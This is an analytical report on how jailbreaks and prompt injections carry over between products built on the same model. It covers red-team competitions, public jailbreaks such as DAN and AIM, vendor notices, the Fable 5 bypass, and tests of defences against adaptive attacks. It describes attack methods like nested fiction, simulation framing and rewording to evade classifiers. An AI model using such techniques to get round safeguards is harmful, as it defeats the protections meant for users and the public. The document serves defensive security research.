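Attacks that beat robust models usually worked on weaker ones, but attacks that beat weak models seldom worked on robust ones. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on robust models exploit more basic weaknesses in how models follow instructions. Selection may explain part of the pattern, since an attack has to be strong to beat a robust model. Participants could also see what had worked on one model and adapt it for another, which would make transfer look more common than it is.

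A newer model from the same developer can be much harder to attack. Of the whole set of attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% worked on Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the competition.

These replays tried attacks on different models in the same deployment, whereas the email assistant and the tutoring app are different deployments of the same model. The researchers also repeated attacks on the same model and scenario where they had first worked, and many failed. Even on the Claude and GPT models, where repeated attacks worked relatively often, the success rate was only 50% or somewhat higher. So if a jailbreak from the email assistant fails once on the tutoring app, the cause may be chance rather than a difference between the products. A fair test would repeat each attack several times on both.

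### What an attacker can reuse

Jailbreaks should be easier to move between applications than prompt injections. A pupil could paste the staff member's request, disguised as a scene in a novel, into the tutoring app unchanged, but the email written to steal private messages would be useless there.

The chance that an injection succeeds is roughly

P(success) = P(text reaches the model) × P(model obeys) × P(application allows the action)

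where each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Sharing weights makes only the second probability similar in two products. In the tutoring app, the first and third are both zero. For a jailbreak by a user who only wants text, the first probability is 1, and the third is also 1 unless a filter blocks the answer.

*Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) tested 34 models for use in agents. It deals mainly with what a model does with a poisoned document, and notes that it cannot measure how likely an application is to retrieve that document.

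The 2026 competition likewise did the first and third steps for its participants. The organisers placed the attacker's text directly in front of the agent, and participants could read the conversation up to that point and knew which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues note that real attackers would first have to find out details such as tool names and the identifiers of particular emails. The competition's success rates therefore mostly measure how readily the models obey and cannot show how hard it is to adapt an injection to an unfamiliar product. The early tests of commercial applications are better evidence on that point, because the attackers had no inside information. Stock prompts partly worked on two of ten applications, and tailored ones worked on eight.

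The competition data show that part of an injection can be reused. The researchers grouped successful attacks that had nearly the same wording. The largest group contained 63 attacks that presented the situation as a simulation with its own controls. Between them, these attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker can reuse the text that gets a model to follow instructions in a web page or an email, but has to rewrite the instructions themselves for each application.

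Such reuse was uncommon. The researchers found five groups, which contained only 117 attacks in total. In each of the four groups that spanned the most scenarios, one participant had written all the attacks. Other participants may not have tried their best wording in more than one scenario.

The competition also roughly tests whether the application or the model determines which methods work. The researchers sorted the attacks into 27 strategies and ranked them by success. The top three strategies differed between agents that call specialised tools, agents that write code and agents that operate a screen, with only one strategy appearing in more than one list. By contrast, text imitating the model's own reasoning, an attack that Ye and colleagues explain by role confusion, was among the top three for the GPT models, the Claude models and the open models. The comparison fits the idea that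 models share a tendency to obey, while applications determine what an attacker can do with it. But it is not a controlled experiment, because participants chose their own targets and some used one strategy throughout.

Results for individual models also varied between applications. Participants found at least one successful attack on Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, although the weights were the same throughout. They found at least one on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37, but attacks on it succeeded 16.2% of the time when it operated a screen and 8.9% when it called specialised tools. A test of one product can therefore miss serious weaknesses in another built on the same model, particularly if the model resists most attacks.

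**Ease of attack.** An injection may be hard to transfer to another application and still be the easier attack wherever it is possible. In the 2025 competition, indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct attacks by the user in 5.7%. The gap was widest for forbidden actions (36.8% versus 4.2%) and narrower for forbidden content (15.9% versus 4.8%). The direct and indirect attacks used different scenarios, which may explain some of the gap.

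The order has since reversed in at least one test. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) found that three agent frameworks, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Agents SDK, resisted indirect injections better than direct attacks, by more than 20 percentage points. The researchers suggest that these agents have become good at resisting common injection patterns but still trust user requests more. The two tests used different attacks and models, so improved training is only one possible explanation.

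An injection's success also depends on how it reaches the agent. *ClawSafety* compared three routes into OpenClaw, an agent framework. On average, attacks succeeded 69.4% of the time when hidden in a skill (a file of instructions that extends what an agent can do), 60.5% in emails and 38.4% on web pages. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 55%, 45% and 20%. A product that loads skills from strangers would be much easier to attack than one that only reads web pages, even if both used the same weights and framework.

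### Defences that change the comparison

Some defences change the model's weights and so affect every product that uses those weights. Others belong to one application, so an attack can fail there but still work on another product built on the same model.

Instruction-hierarchy training changes the model's weights. It mainly addresses prompt injection and users who override an operator's rules, for example by extracting the system prompt. It does less against the staff member who asks for a dangerous recipe, because that person is entitled to give instructions. Guo and colleagues gave GPT-5-Mini extra training of this kind, which would help both the email assistant and the tutoring app if the provider adopted it.

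Training a model to resist prompt injection does not guarantee a good result. Meta's SecAlign-70B had such training, yet the 2026 competition organisers' selection of successful attacks included 217 against it and 44 against Claude Opus 4.5, even though they tested SecAlign-70B in fewer scenarios. The two models differ in much more than this training, so the comparison cannot show whether it helped SecAlign-70B.

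**Safety classifiers** mainly address jailbreaks, because they detect dangerous content. A provider can run different classifiers for different customers. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, are one model with two sets of safeguards. A jailbreak that gets past the shared model's training could still fail in the product with the stricter classifier. The competition on indirect injection could not measure this effect, because the organisers had asked for such classifiers to be switched off.

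An operator can also use a separate classifier built to detect injections. In *The Framing Gap*, one such classifier flagged every reworded attack and no harmless text. But the researchers had not designed those attacks to fool the classifier, and attackers who adapt to a defence usually do better against it.

**Limits on untrusted data** address prompt injection by restricting what the application will do, whatever the model tries. Dziemian and colleagues recommend designs that keep untrusted text from controlling an agent's actions. One that they cite is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). In the email assistant, it would work as follows:

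1. A staff member asks the assistant to answer the morning's complaints.
2. One model, which sees this request but none of the emails, writes a short program. The program fetches each complaint, finds the order number, looks up the order and drafts a reply to the sender.
3. A second model reads the emails and extracts the order numbers. It has no tools.
4. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where every piece of data came from. Before each tool call, it checks the data against rules such as "send order details only to the customer who placed the order".

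If an outsider's email contains an instruction to forward other customers' messages, the second model may try to follow it, but the model cannot send anything, and the email cannot add a forwarding step to the program. The same injection could succeed at another retailer that gives the same model direct access to its mailbox.

This protection makes an agent less flexible. The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that fixed limits on actions give strong guarantees but reduce what an agent can do. A request to "do whatever each customer asks" would be hard to carry out, because the first model has to plan the work before the emails have been read. The survey also describes spotlighting, a less restrictive approach in which the application marks untrusted text with special tokens. Spotlighting leaves the agent free to act on what it reads, but the model still has to interpret the marks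 correctly.

Some attacks would also get past CaMeL's limits. An outsider could give a false order number or lie about a damaged parcel, and the program would process the claim like any other. CaMeL would not stop a staff member's jailbreak either, since that involves no untrusted data.

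## Records of public jailbreaks: how fast they spread and how long they last

A pupil who wants the tutoring app to break its rules is unlikely to write a search program or spend weeks on a competition, because copying a jailbreak posted online is easier. Public jailbreaks also leave a record of when a prompt first appeared, when it reached other sites, and which version of a model it stopped working on. These records give a rough idea of how long products built on one model stay exposed to the same prompt.

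### From forum to forum

For *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and two open datasets. Users had labelled 1,405 of them as jailbreaks.

Shen and colleagues sorted the jailbreaks by similarity of wording into 131 groups. Most had fewer than nine prompts, and these small groups appeared on average in two sources, over 42 days. The 11 largest groups appeared on average in seven sources, over 208 days, and 24 accounts shared them. The researchers suggest that people pass on and adapt the prompts that work. On GPT-3.5, however, prompts from the large groups succeeded only slightly more often than a sample from the small groups (68.5% versus 64.4% of the time).

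The earliest large group contains DAN ("do anything now"), which tells ChatGPT to play a character without rules. The group's first prompt appeared on Reddit on 8 January 2023, and variants reached other Reddit forums and Discord about a month later. On average, a group reached websites 23 days after it first appeared on Reddit or Discord.

Groups of prompts that started on Discord spread more slowly. One took 109 days to reach websites and 142 days to reach Reddit, apparently because the people sharing it asked others to keep it off public platforms. A provider that watches only public forums would have learned of these prompts months late.

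Most of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks did so only once. The most prolific account refined and shared 36 prompts over 250 days, and its owner soon moved from attacking GPT-3.5 to attacking GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

Shen and colleagues tested 55 prompts from the large groups on six models, using 390 questions based on OpenAI's list of forbidden uses. The best prompt for each model succeeded at least 91% of the time, although people had written most of the prompts for ChatGPT. These rates overstate the prompts' danger, because the questions covered topics such as legal opinions and political lobbying. GPT-3.5 answered 41.0% of the questions without a jailbreak. The questions about illegal activity are a better measure of that danger, and on those the prompts raised the average success rate from 5.3% to 51.7%.

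Five prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for more than 240 days. It may have worked for much less time than that.

### The same prompts on successive versions

OpenAI let developers choose between dated versions of its models, so researchers could run old prompts on new versions. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) tested AIM, a role-play jailbreak that users had voted the best in a large public collection. They combined it with 100 sensitive questions and judged the answers by hand. *All in How You Ask for It* (2024) tested a set of hand-written jailbreaks on three versions of GPT-3.5. The table gives success rates in per cent for the March, June and November 2023 versions.

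| Study | Jailbreaks | Model | March | June | November |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | AIM | GPT-4 | 78 | 31 | Not tested |
| Chen and colleagues | AIM | GPT-3.5 | 100 | 96 | Not tested |
| Shen and colleagues | Large groups | GPT-3.5 | 68.5 | 67.1 | 10.3 |
| Shen and colleagues | Small groups | GPT-3.5 | 64.4 | 61.4 | 16.2 |
| *All in How You Ask for It* | Hand-written set | GPT-3.5 | 77.2 | 66.1 | 51.3 |

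In three months AIM lost more than half its effect on GPT-4 and almost none on GPT-3.5, although OpenAI made both models and used both in ChatGPT. The June version of GPT-4 was more cautious in general, answering 5% of the same questions without a jailbreak, down from 21%, so OpenAI may not have targeted AIM specifically.

Developers could still use the March version of GPT-4 after the June version came out, so two products running "GPT-4" could differ greatly in their exposure to a well-known jailbreak. If the retailer's email assistant had stayed on the March version and the tutoring firm's app had moved to the June one, AIM would have worked about two and a half times as often on the email assistant.

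The November drop in Shen and colleagues' results looks more like a targeted repair. The November version answered 41.6% of the questions when they were asked alone, but only 10.3% with a typical public jailbreak added. The model even refused to add one and one when the sum came with a jailbreak that no longer worked. OpenAI had probably added a defence that recognised the jailbreak prompts themselves, whatever the question.

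That defence arrived between 13 June and 6 November, five to ten months after the first DAN prompt appeared on Reddit. OpenAI seems to have blocked some individual prompts earlier. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023) compared successive versions of DAN and found that older ones succeeded less often, which it attributes to OpenAI banning them. Users had already written a newer version, which worked in all 200 attempts.

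Small changes in wording also weakened the November defence. Shen and colleagues reworded the prompts with software or added typos to them. The best prompt's success rate rose from 47.7% to as much as 85.7%, and finding a version that beat the original usually took fewer than four attempts. The average over all the prompts rose from 10.3% to at most 38.8%, which is still below the rate for plain questions.

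*All in How You Ask for It* and Shen and colleagues tested the same November version of GPT-3.5 and found jailbreak success rates of 51.3% and 10.3%, respectively. They used different prompts and questions, so either rate alone is weak evidence of how well public jailbreaks in general still worked. Both found a decline. *All in How You Ask for It* also tested a program that writes new prompts for each target. It succeeded more than 80% of the time on all three versions, so a fix that stops known prompts may do nothing against someone who writes new ones.

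*JailbreakRadar* (2024) reran a set of attacks every two weeks. On GPT-3.5, all became less effective over time except PAIR, in which a second model keeps rewriting the prompt until it works. Results on GPT-4 were steadier. Providers often improve safety training without mentioning it in release notes, so outsiders may learn of a repair only by repeating an attack. *JailbreakRadar* found small fluctuations even after GPT-3.5 had moved to a new dated version, and suggests that OpenAI may have kept changing the model.

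### Notices that name many vendors

Security researchers report some jailbreaks to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has passed on reports of software vulnerabilities to the companies concerned since 1988. Some CERT/CC notices concern a single product, such as *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), which describes a jailbreak that works by asking the model about a particular period of history.

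A second notice, CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), came out three months later, on 25 April 2025, and covered most of the industry. CERT/CC revised it four days later. The first jailbreak sets one fictional scenario inside another. The second, The Hacker News (2025) reported, starts by asking the model how it should not reply to a request.

Cyber Security News' *New Inception Jailbreak Attack Bypasses ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, & Copilot* lists eight affected services, from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, DeepSeek, Anthropic, X, Meta and Mistral, and reports that nearly identical prompts worked on all of them. CyberMaterial reports that the second of the two jailbreaks affected every service except Meta's, and that both were considered low in severity.

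The notice is good evidence that a general technique can work on models with separate weights and makers. It is much weaker evidence about models that share a base. The jailbreaks worked on Microsoft's Copilot, which used OpenAI's models, but they also worked on six services with no such relationship to ChatGPT, so that relationship may not be why Copilot was vulnerable.

A list of affected services also doesn't give success rates. It would include a service where the jailbreak worked once in a hundred attempts as well as one where it worked every time. A claim that a jailbreak "works on all models" may mean only that someone kept trying it on each model until it worked once.

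Claims from security companies need similar care. In August 2025, two start-ups reported jailbreaking GPT-5 a day after its release, according to Security Boulevard's *It Took a Day for SPLX, NeuralTrust to Jailbreak OpenAI’s GPT-5* (2025). SPLX called the model "nearly unusable" for businesses without a system prompt, and found that OpenAI's own system prompt still left large gaps. It also found the older GPT-4o safer in several configurations. Both companies sell protection against such attacks. Their reports show that known techniques still worked on a new model, but the one-day figure measures only how long the companies took to publish.

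### Jailbreaks missing from the record

People post the jailbreaks that work and seldom mention those that failed, so public collections cannot show what share of jailbreaks carry over from one product to another. Measuring that share requires a controlled experiment.

Many successful jailbreaks stay private. 0DIN, a company that pays researchers for jailbreaks, shows 61 reports in its public list, *Public Disclosures*, and withholds another 601. Its customers get access hundreds of days before publication, so a public report may be dated long after the jailbreak was discovered. Measuring from publication would then make the repair look faster than it was.

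Some reports never lead to a public record. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes a universal jailbreak that Barton-Cooper reported to SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, in October 2025. He sent screenshots of several dangerous answers and received only an automated reply. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company ignored such a report or quietly fixed the fault. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some reports, but their programmes on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons require researchers to keep their findings secret.

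A finder may also announce a technique but withhold the details. Pliny the Prompter, also known as Pliny the Liberator, did this in July 2026 with a technique that supposedly works on different vendors' models. Withholding a dangerous prompt is sensible, but it keeps most people from checking whether the prompt works. Without independent tests, the announcement can't count as a measurement of transfer.

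### Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

The jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 has an unusually complete record, because the US government intervened and Anthropic had to explain itself in public. Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use and offered Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners who work on defending software. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the main dates:

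- **9 June:** Anthropic releases both models.
- **12 June:** The government imposes export controls that bar foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic cannot check users' nationality in real time, so it suspends both models for everyone.
- **26 June:** The government allows a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again.
- **30 June:** The government lifts the controls.
- **1 July:** Anthropic makes Fable 5 available worldwide again.

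The controls followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that made Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reports that Amazon apparently took its findings to Anthropic first. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also reportedly spoke to US officials, though about the abilities of the most advanced models in general.

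The government's reasons are known only second-hand. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the order cited national security but gave no details, and officials had presented their evidence only verbally.

There was reason for concern even if Amazon's examples were not serious. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people, and only the safeguards kept those abilities from Fable 5's users. Testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before release, yet a bypass still came to light within three days. On 12 June, an official could reasonably have worried that the same method would unlock abilities that Amazon had not tried.

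The bypass was essentially a request to fix flawed code. On 12 June Anthropic called it narrow and said the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. Anthropic later tested other models on the examples in Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

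Anthropic also said it had set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones would get through. In its view, the bypass had let through only requests in this safety margin, which fits Katie Moussouris's view of the case.

The comparison with other models is strong evidence that Amazon's examples gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because a method that works on easy vulnerabilities might also work on hard ones that only Mythos 5 could find. Anthropic reported that the technique had exposed no such abilities, but it had a large commercial interest in that conclusion. It also reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted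 the controls only after Anthropic had changed the safeguards, so its decision does not show that it agreed with Anthropic about the original bypass.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests than before.

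The repair took at most 18 days from the government's order, compared with five months or more for the forum prompts of 2023. This is probably close to the fastest repair a provider can manage, because Anthropic had a specific report to work from and two suspended products. Few jailbreaks will get the same attention. The 99% figure applies to the technique in Amazon's report, and Shen and colleagues' results with reworded prompts suggest that variants would be a harder test.

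The classifier protects only products whose traffic passes through it. If the email assistant and the tutoring app both reached the model through the provider's standard service, they would get the fix at the same time, without either company doing anything.

### Hours of expert work

Experts can break new models much faster than providers can repair them. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied for the test, including in multi-turn agentic tasks. The jailbreak took six hours to develop, according to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*, and a configuration problem then prevented the institute from checking OpenAI's repair.

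The next model's safeguards did not last much longer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July, describes several rounds of testing on the company's new flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol. In each round, the institute found new universal jailbreaks for cyber requests, often within hours, and reported them to OpenAI, which then improved its safeguards. Some of the jailbreaks let the model work through long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and appeared to leave its abilities intact.

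By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks in the institute's reports. The institute expected further testing to reveal similar ones. OpenAI's fixes therefore seem to have removed particular jailbreaks but not the weakness behind them, much as with DAN in 2023.

OpenAI gave the institute information that an ordinary attacker would lack: the exact wording of the safety policy, the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and the classifiers' verdicts in real time. Without this information, an attacker would probably need longer than a few hours, though the system card gives no estimate of how much longer.

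OpenAI also searched for universal jailbreaks automatically, using more than 700,000 hours of computing on graphics processors. It measured the best one on CyberGym, a set of tasks that involve software vulnerabilities:

| Condition | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak, nothing blocked | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, nothing blocked | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak, original safeguards | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak, improved safeguards | 0% |

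The jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability, so the rate stayed low almost entirely because of the safeguards. The 0% again applies to one attack, after OpenAI had strengthened its defences against it.

Part of this defence is a set of classifiers that read the activations of GPT-5.6 Sol and its cheaper relative Terra as they generate text. OpenAI trains these classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models. Fixing a jailbreak through Sol's classifiers would protect every product that uses Sol, but not automatically those that use Terra, even if the same jailbreak worked on both.

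### Public techniques in new combinations

In July 2026, the non-profit FAR.AI compared the safeguards of four leading models under the same conditions. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) took most of the attacks in *AI Security Leaderboard* from papers, code repositories and forums. They expected providers to have blocked the exact prompts that were widely circulated, so they wrote new prompts using the same methods.

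The researchers broke the jailbreaks down into 67 components, such as a fictional setting, a persona or a way of encoding text. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester designed another 500. None of the attacks adapted to the model's responses.

The researchers then tested each combination in three rounds of harmful requests in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. To reach the last round in an area, a combination had to succeed on at least half of a small sample of requests, and then on at least half of a larger one. The researchers counted it as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded in the last round on at least 75% of all 72 requests in that area.

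| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random | Universal, of 500 by an expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks in at least one area. The estimate of over $14,000 comes from FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). All the costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than as prices.

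In a check against 600 human labels, the automated judges wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes but missed 23.6% of real successes, so the true number of universal jailbreaks is probably higher than reported. The researchers did not check whether the dangerous answers were accurate.

The zero results for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol do not rule out a large number of working jailbreaks. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, the true share that work is probably below about 0.3%, but 0.3% of 100 million combinations is 300,000. FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.5, which the UK AI Security Institute had broken in six hours. Both results can be right, because the safeguards stopped FAR.AI's fixed prompts but not the institute's experts, who had time to change their approach after each failure.

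FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in the week of 13 July, after Anthropic had added its new classifier, and tested GPT-5.6 Sol shortly after OpenAI had blocked the jailbreaks found in pre-release testing. The results therefore cannot show how either model would have done a month earlier.

Random and expert attacks exposed the same weak points, with a rank correlation of 0.93 between their average success rates across the two vulnerable models and five areas. Some components raised success on both Grok and Gemini in every area, while others helped on only one of the models. The methods that produced hundreds of universal jailbreaks on Grok produced none on Claude. A general technique can therefore work on models from different makers, but its success depends heavily on the safeguards each maker has added.

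Upgrading to a new model version does not always give an operator more protection against jailbreaks. FAR.AI tested Grok 4.3 two weeks before Grok 4.5. The expert's combinations included 10 universal jailbreaks for biological requests on the older version and none on the newer. In the other four areas, the newer version had about as many universal jailbreaks as the older one, or more.

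## What a safety evaluation done on one date can show

FAR.AI's comparison describes four models as they were in July 2026. It is a point-in-time evaluation, a safety test of one version of a system on one date, using the attacks known then. Most published safety results are of this kind. For example, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that combines four public tests with a new one, which checks whether models' refusals withstand common adversarial techniques. The article gives the results at launch on 1 December and refers readers to a separate leaderboard for later ones.

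Suppose a tester tries to break the retailer's email assistant in January and fails. In March, a pupil finds a new jailbreak on the tutoring app and posts it online. The assistant runs on the same weights as the app, so the jailbreak may well work there too, even though the retailer has changed nothing and nobody has attacked its product since the test. Each product is exposed to jailbreaks found on any other product that uses the same model, and many people search for jailbreaks in a popular model.

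This argument depends on new techniques continuing to appear and carrying over between deployments. The public record since 2023 leaves little doubt that they keep appearing. How often they carry over varies a lot, from attacks that work on only one product to the template in the 2025 competition that worked in over half the scenarios on one model.

### No successes in 300 attempts

Suppose the January tester made 300 attempts and none succeeded. The true success rate, p, could still be above zero. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of no successes is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

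(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of attempts. Even 1% would be too high for the email assistant, since outsiders can keep sending emails.

The upper limit is higher if the attempts were not independent. If the tester sent 30 prompts ten times each, and each prompt works either almost always or almost never, the test had effectively only 30 independent attempts, and the limit is nearly 10%. A judge that overlooks successes also raises the limit. With judges that miss 23.6% of successes, as FAR.AI's did, the limit for 300 independent attempts would be 1.3%.

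More attempts lower the limit, but only for attacks drawn the same way as those in the test. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol among its random combinations, yet the UK AI Security Institute's experts had found several in pre-release testing. Real attackers look for whatever the testers missed instead of drawing attacks at random.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* partly addresses this problem. The company tests new model releases on benchmarks that it keeps private, so that the test items stay out of training data, and it gets its attacks from public competitions. In its report of 17 November 2026, attacks seeking help with chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of getting past the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in one attempt. If attempts were independent, 50 attempts would have about an even chance of at least one success. But the sample would not include a technique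 that nobody used in the competitions.

### How long a clean result lasts

A simple model shows how fast a clean result could go out of date. Its numbers are illustrative and do not come from measurements. Suppose that in January no existing attack worked. New techniques then appear at random, λ of them a month on average, and each has a probability q of breaking the system. The chance that the system is still unbroken after t months is

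P(t) = e^(−λqt)

If an average of two new techniques appear each month (λ = 2) and each has a 10% chance of working (q = 0.1), the chance that none has worked after six months is e^(−1.2), or about 30%. The table shows how much this chance varies with q when λ is fixed at 2.

| Chance that each new technique works | Still unbroken after 1 month | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
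| 2% | 96% | 79% | 62% |
| 10% | 82% | 30% | 9% |
| 30% | 55% | 3% | Under 0.1% |

Which row applies surely differs between systems, since FAR.AI used the same methods on Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5 and found hundreds of universal jailbreaks on the first and none on the second. A clean result could stay valid for a year or more if the system is well defended, but might hold for less than a month if it is weak.

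The same 10% can also mean very different outcomes for a group of products. If 50 products each have a 10% chance of falling to a particular new technique, five will fail on average. If their weaknesses are independent, usually between one and nine will fail, and the chance that half or more fail together is about one in a trillion. If all 50 share one flaw, there is a 90% chance that none fails and a 10% chance that they all do.

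Products with the same weights probably fall somewhere between failing independently and all failing together. Suppose a technique has a 20% chance of working against the shared weights, and that when it does, each product's own prompt and filters stop it half the time. Each product again has a 10% chance of failing, but there is an 80% chance that none of the 50 fail and a 20% chance that about 25 fail at once.

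A shared flaw does make testing more efficient, because one thorough test can find it for all 50 products, which would need separate tests if their weaknesses were independent. Because jailbreaks transfer between products, a clean result is less likely to last but more likely to hold for the other products on the day of the test. The tester still has to check what stopped the attacks. If the tutoring app's own classifier blocked them, the result does not carry over to the email assistant, which has no such classifier.

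### Defences that passed fixed tests

A clean result can also be misleading on the day of the test if the attacks used were too weak. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had typically tested the defence against a fixed list of old attacks or a general search program not adapted to it.

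Nasr and colleagues instead used adaptive attackers, which revise their attacks based on how the system responds. Some of the attackers were programs, and the researchers also held an online competition with more than 500 participants. The table gives the programs' success rates against seven of the defences.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Over 95% |
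| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a prompt optimised to block jailbreaks | 98% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model against injections | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| PIGuard | Detects injections with a separate model | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

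The fixed attacks in the same benchmark had success rates as low as 1% against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, and 2% against SecAlign. When the researchers compared the search program with human attackers on a selection of scenarios, the program succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time.

These defences failed because someone tried harder to break them, not because time had passed, so repeating the original tests every month would have kept producing the same reassuring result. For an operator, a test that is too weak is a more basic problem than one that is old.

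The study does not show that a commercial product would be as easy to break. The researchers gave their attackers plenty of computing power to find out whether they could break each defence, not how much effort it took. Their program could also see the detectors' confidence scores, which an outsider emailing the retailer could not. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers. They also point out that no test can prove a defence robust, since a tester can only try hard to break it and fail.

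### Expert time

If a clean result means only that testers tried and failed, it matters how hard they tried. The UK AI Security Institute measures how long experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. On the first, an expert took 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness. On the second, the institute had to develop a new jailbreak, which took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. The institute had by then found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

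The 40-fold increase comes from only two systems, and the institute stresses that progress has been uneven. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, gave a figure of five hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In data from the 2025 competition, scores on a standard test of scientific knowledge accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The institute attributes the differences mostly to how much effort companies put into their defences.

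The UK AI Security Institute's results from 2026 are hard to add to this series. It needed six hours to break GPT-5.5 and repeatedly jailbroke GPT-5.6 Sol, often within hours, but these tests involved cyber requests, and the testers had inside information for GPT-5.6 Sol. In February 2026 it also announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If a program can search for jailbreaks, expert hours will overstate the difficulty for anyone who has the program, and the cost of computing may become the better measure.

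Because jailbreaks transfer, the effort of finding one can also be spread across many products. If a jailbreak that took seven hours to find works on 50 products, the search took about eight minutes per product. Once someone posts it, later attackers hardly have to search, which is how an expert could break the first of the institute's two systems in 10 minutes. The estimate of over $14,000 in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* is also for finding a jailbreak that nobody has shared.

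The effort needed to find the first jailbreak still matters. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that Boko Haram, an armed group, trains its members in jailbreaking. A group like that may depend on what others have published. The institute argues that strong defences on the most capable systems can delay the point at which dangerous abilities become cheap and widely available. It calls this delay an adaptation buffer, during which governments and companies can prepare. A test that measures the effort needed to break a system helps to estimate how long the buffer might be, even if every system breaks eventually.

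### Repairs can spread too

The illustrative model left out repairs. Suppose the provider blocks each working technique r months after it appears. On any given day, the system is then open to attack only if a working technique has appeared within the last r months. The chance that it is not open to attack is

e^(−λqr)

however long ago the test took place. With λq still at 0.2 a month and a repair time of 18 days, as in the Fable 5 case, this is about 89%. With five months, the shortest repair time consistent with the record of the 2023 forum prompts, it is about 37%. An operator choosing between providers might therefore learn more from how quickly each one fixes jailbreaks than from the date of its last test.

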